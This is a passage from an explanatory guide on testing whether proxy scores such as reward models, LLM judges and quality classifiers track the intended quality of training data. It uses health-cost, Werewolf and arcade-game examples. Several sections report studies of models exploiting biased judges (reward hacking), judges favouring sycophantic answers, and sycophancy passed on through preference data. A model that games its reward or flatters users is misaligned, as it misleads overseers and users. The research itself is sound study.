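To test whether the label was responsible, they trained three new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the top 3% of patients chosen by each model.

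| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all the outcomes fairly well, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have justified choosing any of the labels. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

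Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores, but their referrals corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, from cost to an index of both health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. However, the measure of success was close to the new label, and the researchers did not test whether patients became healthier. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

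### The comparison with training data

The health-cost case is the closest match to data selection. A classifier that filters web pages also learns from a convenient label and then ranks new pages, so it can predict the label accurately and still select the wrong pages.

In Werewolf, every villager on the winning side gets the same credit, just as every hen in a successful cage did in the hen experiments. When different agents play the six good-side seats, like unrelated hens sharing a cage, much of the credit goes to agents that contributed little. When one model plays all six seats, like a cage of clones, the result is a much better measure of how that model plays. Ellen and colleagues also point out that selection cannot change the population's average win rate in contests with one winner and one loser. For the same reason, a model that plays only copies of itself wins half its games on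 average, however much its play improves.

The distinction between patients and trials also applies to reward models. A reward model's scores may track quality well across the answers in a pool, as the surrogate does across patients, but that doesn't establish that a training method that raises the scores more will also raise quality more. A trial corresponds to a whole training run, so the equivalent of ten trials would be at least ten runs with different methods, each checked against a gold measure.

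Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Hens pass on genes, which change slowly and are reshuffled by breeding, while a model copies behaviour from text and can learn to limit it to certain situations, such as when it plays a wolf. The size of a correlated response in cattle is therefore a poor guide to how fast a side trait will grow in a model. Deaths are also much easier to count than lies or unsound arguments, so a developer may miss a similar failure even with a good control group.

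Unlike breeders, developers can save a model before each round of selection and go back to it. When dairy breeders discovered that fertility had declined, they had to breed it back over many generations.

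## How to check whether a proxy tracks the intended quality

A developer can learn a good deal about a proxy before training a model on it. The table lists the checks in the order a developer would run them, starting with those that require fewer resources.

| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples from every score range | A score that stops tracking quality near the top | Faults too rare for the sample, and mistakes in the gold measure |
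| Compare the selected data with the pool | A rise in any trait the developer measures | Traits nobody measures or that no single example shows |
| Edit one feature at a time | A score that responds to the feature itself | Features nobody thinks to edit |
| Search for bad examples that score well | Rare or extreme faults | Faults the search doesn't reach |
| Train on selected and on random data | Harm from lost variety or lost quantity | Effects that appear only in larger models or later rounds |
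| Test the trained model on a measure kept out of selection | Gains that exist only on the proxy | Errors that both measures share |

### Write down the target quality

The developer should describe the target quality before looking at any scores, in enough detail that two people could apply it separately. For Werewolf, "good reasoning" is too vague, while "each accusation follows from votes or statements that the player cites" is easier to apply. The developer also has to settle awkward cases in the description, such as whether a wolf's skilful bluff counts as good play or as a side trait.

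The developer then needs a gold measure to compare the proxy with, much as Prentice's criteria compare a surrogate with a true outcome. Experienced Werewolf players could grade individual arguments without being told who won, so that the result doesn't influence their grades. If two graders often disagree about the same argument, no proxy can agree closely with both of them.

A gold measure can also be too weak to recognise very good work. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains this for search engines, which researchers grade against an answer key. A search engine that is better than whoever wrote the key will lose marks where its choices differ from the key. A developer who wants reasoning better than the graders' own needs another kind of gold measure, such as checking proofs by computer.

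### Label more examples from the top of the pool

Developers often check a score by labelling a random sample and reporting the correlation between score and quality. This figure is misleading because it describes the whole pool, while the developer will train only on the top of it. If score and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of r, the correlation within a top-scoring group is

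r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of the scores in that group divided by their standard deviation in the pool. For the top tenth, u is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.6 over the whole pool becomes 0.29. In the top hundredth it is 0.23. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The scores in the top tenth are close together, but the part of quality that the score doesn't capture varies as much as before.

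Nothing is wrong with the score in this example, and stricter selection still raises average quality. The developer should therefore compare the correlation in the top tenth with 0.29, not 0.6. A correlation near or below zero would be a warning. But 100 labels are too few to measure the correlation well, since a true value of 0.29 would usually produce an estimate between 0.1 and 0.46.

Comparing average quality across bands of proxy scores works better. A random sample of 300 examples would contain only about three from the top 1%, so the developer could label 100 from the top 1%, 100 from the next 9% and 100 from the rest. If the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.6 over the whole pool, the top 1% should be about 0.6 standard deviations better than the next 9%. With 100 labels in each band, that gap is about five times its sampling error. Weighting the three bands' averages by 1%, 9%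 and 90% gives an average for the whole pool. Even if none of the 100 examples from the top 1% has a fault, about 3% of that band could still be faulty.

A proxy can agree closely with people overall but much less on the best systems. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) examined 75 search systems that both people and a language-model judge had graded. Across all the systems, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Among the 20 systems that people rated highest, τ was 0.51, which means that the judge and the people disagreed about 24% of pairs. Some of this drop comes from range restriction (correlations tend to be lower among systems of similar quality), and some may be chance, because people graded the results of only 27 searches. Whatever the cause, the judge was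 a poor guide to which of the leading systems was best.

Agreement between a proxy and the intended quality can be weakest at low scores rather than at the top. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares a judge's scores for 64 emotional-support conversations with the participants' own ratings. The overall correlation was 0.40, but the judge's scores were most informative in the upper half of their range and least informative at the low end. The pattern is uncertain with 64 conversations, but a developer can't assume where a score will be weakest.

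### Compare the selected data with the pool

The next check is to compare the selected data with the pool it came from on the same traits. Length is the easiest to measure, and the developer should look at the longest few percent of examples as well as the average. For games, the developer should count roles, since keeping only winners can change the mix of roles, as it would in Werewolf. The developer should also count examples from each source, because one prolific agent or website may supply a large part of the selected data.

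Honesty is harder to measure because a grader has to read the examples. Graders shouldn't know which examples passed the filter, and they need a rule for separating faults from appropriate behaviour. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes instructions for a language-model grader to check whether an answer is sycophantic, overconfident or too long. The grader counts a trait only if the user's request doesn't justify it, so a long answer isn't penalised when the question needs one.

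Detecting a change in a rare trait requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 examples from the pool and the same number from the selected data.

A trait that becomes more common may be part of the target quality, rather than a side trait, if it is also more common in examples that score highly on the gold measure.

### Edit one feature at a time

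Comparing the selected data with the pool shows which traits became more common, but not which of them raise the score. Long answers may score well because of their length or because they are more complete. To separate the two, the developer can change an answer's length without changing its content, then score it again.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness this way. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewriting may also change an answer's grammar or tone. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

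A proxy's strong response to a feature is a fault only if the gold measure, here human preference, doesn't respond in the same way. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, but the rate varied by feature. The models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so the two disagreed in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Language-model judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

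The edit also has to leave everything else unchanged. *DynaCF* (2026) describes automatic checks that reject an edit if it changes too many of the original words. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a right answer wrong. In structured subjects such as these, the edit must also keep every number.

Developers can test only the features they think of, but software can suggest more. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences, tests them with edited answers and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that one reward model may overvalue, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

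### Search for bad examples that score well

A developer can also try to game the score on purpose. Clarke and Dietz describe a search system that a team built to score well with language-model judges. It pooled the top results of 15 other searches and had GPT-4o sort them. The automatic judge ranked it 5th, while people ranked it 28th. The team needed no special knowledge of the judge, which suggests that ordinary systems could exploit the judge by accident.

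How soon a model exploits a flaw in a proxy depends partly on how often it produces the behaviour the flaw rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes eight training experiments in which researchers deliberately biased the judge, for example towards self-praise. In six, the biased judge's score kept rising while an unbiased judge's score fell or levelled off. The researchers think the other two differed because the model rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance. The model might still have found it in a longer run, so a flaw is worth fixing even if no example in the pool exploits it.

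Disagreement between plausible proxy scores shows which cases to check. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, inferred reward functions from comparisons of which recording of an Atari game was better. Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and their method draws 100,000 of them in five minutes on a laptop. If a way of playing scores well on average but badly on some of these functions, it may be exploiting a gap in the data. For a language model, the developer could train several reward models on the same preferences and have people label the answers on which the reward models' scores differ most. This won't reveal a mistake that all the reward models have learned from the data.

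### How many games a win rate needs

The 95% margin of error for a win rate p over n independent games is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Estimating a win rate near 50% with a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points takes about 2,400 games. With 100 games the margin is almost ten points, and reducing it to one point takes about 9,600. The difference between two models' win rates has a larger margin, because both rates contain error. If each model plays 2,400 separate games against the same opponent, the margin on the difference is 2.8 points.

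Games or comparisons that share a prompt, player or starting position aren't fully independent. Suppose a developer makes 2,400 comparisons by using each of 240 prompts ten times, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then gives about as much information as 860 independent comparisons, and the margin of error grows from 2 points to 3.3.

The margin also covers only chance, not bias in the judge. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a language-model judge's raw scores in 50 repeated experiments. None of the intervals contained the true value. As a remedy, they recommend collecting gold labels for a small sample, learning how the judge's scores convert into gold scores, and testing the conversion on a few gold labels from each new model. The conversion passes if

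average of (gold score − predicted gold score) = 0,

within sampling error.

The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five versions of a chatbot. With gold labels for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order. The conversion failed the test for a version designed to be unhelpful, which the judge had overrated. The gold measure was itself a language model, GPT-5, which may share some of the judge's mistakes. Errors in opposite directions can also average to zero, so a developer should repeat the test within the top score band.

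### A quality filter for arcade games

A hobby project on the arcade game Killer Queen used several of these checks. The game has two teams of five, and the project's model predicts the winner from the state of play. The arcade cabinets record every game, including those where someone is only testing the buttons or a small child is playing. The developers wanted to train the model on competitive games, but nobody had labelled which games were competitive.

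*Rating-Based Quality Classifier Experiments* (2026) describes how developers built and checked a filter for game quality. Regular players often log in, so the developers used games with many logged-in players as examples of good data and a sample of all games as examples of mostly bad data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two using 69 features of the play, excluding login information. They kept 693 tournament games out of training and set the cut-off so that 95% of them passed. They then measured the share of about a million ordinary games that also passed. A lower share suggested a better filter.

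One early version of the classifier appeared to let through only 7.3% of ordinary games. According to *Game Quality Classifier*, an earlier report from the project, the developers had measured this partly on the classifier's training data. On separate games, the figure was about 22%.

The developers then tried to expand the good examples with games that the existing classifier scored highly. Adding 2,000 of them seemed to improve the pass rate by lowering it from 21.6% to 20.9%. But when they trained each version ten times, the average was 21.3% with the extra games and 20.6% without them, so the apparent improvement had been chance. They thought the expansion failed because the new examples only repeated what the classifier already preferred.

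Two later changes have a similar weakness. The developers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the good examples, then added 2,000 high-scoring games with eight logged-in players. They count both changes as successes because the classifier became better at separating good examples from ordinary games. But they seem to have taken the test examples from the same edited set, in which case removing the hard cases made the test easier. The tournament pass rate fell only from 20.6% to 20.5%. Averaging the scores of ten classifiers helped more, lowering it to 19.6%.

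The anchor shows when a filter rejects tournament-style games, but not whether the other rejected games were bad. A filter that discarded good casual games because they didn't resemble tournament games would look like an improvement. The anchor is also small, at about 35 games (5% of 693).

The project also compared how often a trait appeared at different score levels. In a *lockout*, one team has at least two warriors and controls every gate where players become warriors, while the other team has no warriors. *Lockout Analysis* found lockouts in 27% of logged-in games below the cut-off and in 63% to 66% of high-scoring ones. Keeping only the games above the cut-off raises the share with lockouts from 58% to about 63%, based on the report's counts. Tournament games had lockouts 66% of the time, so the filter moved this trait towards its level in good play.

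Most of these experiments scored only the filter, but the project also tested the final model with an earlier version of the filter. *Data Quality Filtering Report* compares games that only the classifier accepted with games that only the login rule accepted, with equal amounts of play from each. The classifier's games produced better predictions at every size tested. *Combined Data Source Scaling Report* compares filtered and unfiltered games at sizes from 2,000 to 200,000. The table shows the prediction error (log loss, lower is better) at the largest size, averaged over ten runs.

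| Training games | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Filtered by quality | 0.5667 |
| Unfiltered, newest | 0.5668 |
| Unfiltered, oldest | 0.5670 |
| At least one player logged in | 0.5682 |
| Unfiltered, random | 0.5686 |

Filtering gave a slightly lower error than a random sample, but so did taking the newest or the oldest games. The 0.002 gap is weak evidence for the filter until someone explains why the random sample did worse than both. The gap was larger with 2,000 games, at 0.007, and the report concludes that more data makes up for lower quality. But the smaller filtered sets contained only the highest-scoring games, so the filter also became looser as the data grew. The developers also tested the final model on the 693 tournament games they had used to set the filter's cut-off. This reuse is mild, but a fresh set of tournament games would have been a cleaner test.

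### Compare filtered data with a random sample

Only training can show whether a filter removes useful variety or too much data. The essential comparison is between a model trained on the filtered data and one trained on a random sample of the same size from the same pool. If the first model performs better, selection improved the data. Comparing it with a model trained on the whole pool shows whether the improvement outweighs the loss of data. The StarCraft experiments did not include the random sample. When the filter keeps winners' transcripts, the developer should also train a model on the losers' transcripts, which the Werewolf researchers did not do.

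Training sets should be matched by the amount of text or play they contain, not by the number of documents, because a filter that favors long documents would otherwise produce a larger training set.

The developer should repeat the comparison at several cut-offs, such as the top half, tenth and hundredth, because a single cut-off can't show whether quality is still rising or has already peaked. The developer should also test more than one model size, since the best filter for a small model can be the worst for a large one. Running each setting several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

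Small test models can mislead for another reason. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 datasets and found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. To a first approximation, one step changes the model's error by

−aη + cη²/2,

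where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and c measures the cost of overshooting. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 4, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 1. At a learning rate of 0.05, A reduces the error more, by 0.045 against 0.039. At 0.2, B does better, by 0.14 against 0.12.

A team training a large model would tune the learning rate to its data, so a test that uses one fixed rate for every dataset can pick the wrong one. Wang and colleagues recommend testing small models with a very low learning rate, at which the first term dominates. Dataset rankings from a 125-million-parameter model then had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. However, they judged the datasets by prediction error on a fixed collection of text, which is also a proxy. A small test at such a low rate also probably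 won't show what happens when a large model has to repeat its data many times.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets to test how well small models predict which data is best for a 1-billion-parameter model. Predicting the best dataset took much less computing power for MMLU or the ARC science questions than for HellaSwag, and some tasks, such as SocialIQA, were hard to predict at every size.

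### Keep one measure out of the selection

A second proxy can show how much of a gain is real if its errors are unrelated to those of the proxy used to select the data. Suppose two scores each equal quality plus independent normal error that varies as much as quality does. A developer keeps the top 1% of the pool by the first score. In standard deviations of quality, the selected examples average 3.77 on the first score, but their true quality averages 1.88. They also average 1.88 on the second score, because the selection did not favour errors in that score.

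If the developer selects on the average of both scores instead, true quality rises to 2.18, because averaging cancels some of the error. But the second score is now 3.26, about 50% too high, so the developer no longer has an accurate measure of quality.

The second score is also misleading if both scores have similar errors, for example because both judges overrate long answers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, selecting on the first score alone gives a second score of 2.83 when true quality is 1.88. The errors of two language-model judges from the same company may be at least this correlated, so a person, a program or a different kind of test is a safer second measure.

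Clarke and Dietz simulated everyone reusing the judge. They had it re-sort the results of all the search systems, then graded the systems with the same judge. The re-sorting improved the systems according to human grades. But among the top 60, agreement between the judge and people fell from a τ of about 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people. Among the top five, the judge's order was closer to the reverse of the human order, though five systems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

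### Whether to train on a measure or test with it

Keeping every good measure for testing would be wasteful, because training on one can make the model better. Suppose a developer can test models for honesty and uses only those that pass. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after passing = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if dishonest).

If half the models are honest, honest models always pass, and 10% of dishonest ones pass, then 91% of the models that pass are honest. Training on the test might raise the share of honest models to 80% but also teach the dishonest ones to pass 80% of the time. Only 83% of the models that pass would then be honest, so keeping the test separate would be better. Training on the test would be better if it raised the honest share to 95%, because 96% of the models that pass would then be honest.

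The developer can't tell from the test which of these happened, because nearly every model passes it in both cases, so at least one measure has to stay out of training. It makes sense to train on measures that are easy to apply to every example and hold out the one closest to the target quality, which is usually impractical to apply to the whole pool.

Even a reserved measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is selecting on the test, as is a company that submits many versions to a leaderboard. Using the reserved measure on small trial runs to choose between training methods is better than using it to pick a final model that may have scored well by luck, but the final test still needs fresh examples.

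### Tracing a trait to its training data

If the trained model has an unwanted trait, the developer can use *data attribution* to try to find the training examples that caused it. One common approach, *influence functions*, estimates how the model's behaviour would change if a given example had more or less weight in training, without retraining the model.

*Concept Influence* (2026) describes methods that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with a trait, such as sycophancy, and then for training examples that strengthen that pattern. When researchers used these methods to filter data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they worked better against sycophancy than influence functions did in both models.

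There may be no clear line between harmful and harmless examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The examples' estimated influence varied gradually, so a developer has to decide how many to remove.

Sometimes the training data contains no examples of the unwanted behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model, abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. Training on preference pairs raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no example of the behaviour in the data. In many of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written the rejected one. The large model gave in to objections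 22.5 times as often as the small one.

Preference training makes a model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, apparently even in ways the answers don't show. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the original data lowered the sycophancy rate to 0.6%. Training a model only to imitate the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did.

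Using an attribution method to remove up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 examples had little effect on sycophancy, though the same method works for other behaviours. As with subliminal learning, a developer who inspected only the data would have missed the problem. Testing the source models for sycophancy would have given a warning before training.

Attribution methods can also mislead. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model during reinforcement learning, so the cause was known. Ranking the training steps only by how much they changed the model found the responsible steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method designed to trace the behaviour. Results for individual examples changed from run to run.

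*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that supports the conclusion they want. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about data. It adds that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

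### When a check fails

The remedy depends on which check failed. If quality peaks at a moderate cut-off and then falls, the developer can select less strictly. If the selected data are good but scarce, the developer can train on the whole pool first and then fine-tune on the selected part, which keeps the benefit of both, as in the StarCraft experiments.

If winners get credit for bad moves, the developer can score individual steps instead of whole games. Step scores usually require an expert or a checker, but Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use only the identity of each player. They estimate a player's skill ρ in each situation and assume that

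P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions.

If a player has a skill of 0.8 and ten legal moves, one of them best, they would choose the best move 82% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. The method learns the skills and the best policy together, so it can learn from a player's strong endgames and give less weight to their weak openings. It outperformed the alternatives in 21 of 23 tests, which covered grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames. But the formula treats mistakes as random, so if most players share a bad habit or a dishonest trick, the method will treat it as skilled play.

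If a side trait increases, the developer can add a constraint, such as taking the top-scoring examples within each role or source so that the mix stays the same as in the pool. Correcting the score itself is riskier. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a reward model's preference for long answers by reweighting its training data according to length alone. On test pairs where superficial style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 42% to 72%. On pairs where style favoured the right answer, it fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, which is below chance. A gentler correction gained 12 points on the first kind of pair and lost 14 on the second. These figures come from single training runs.

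A correction can also replace one unintended trait with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed the harm.

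Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The retrained model will write different answers, and the fixed set doesn't show how the corrected score rates them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the corrected score to at least two starting models, through best-of-n selection or training, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.
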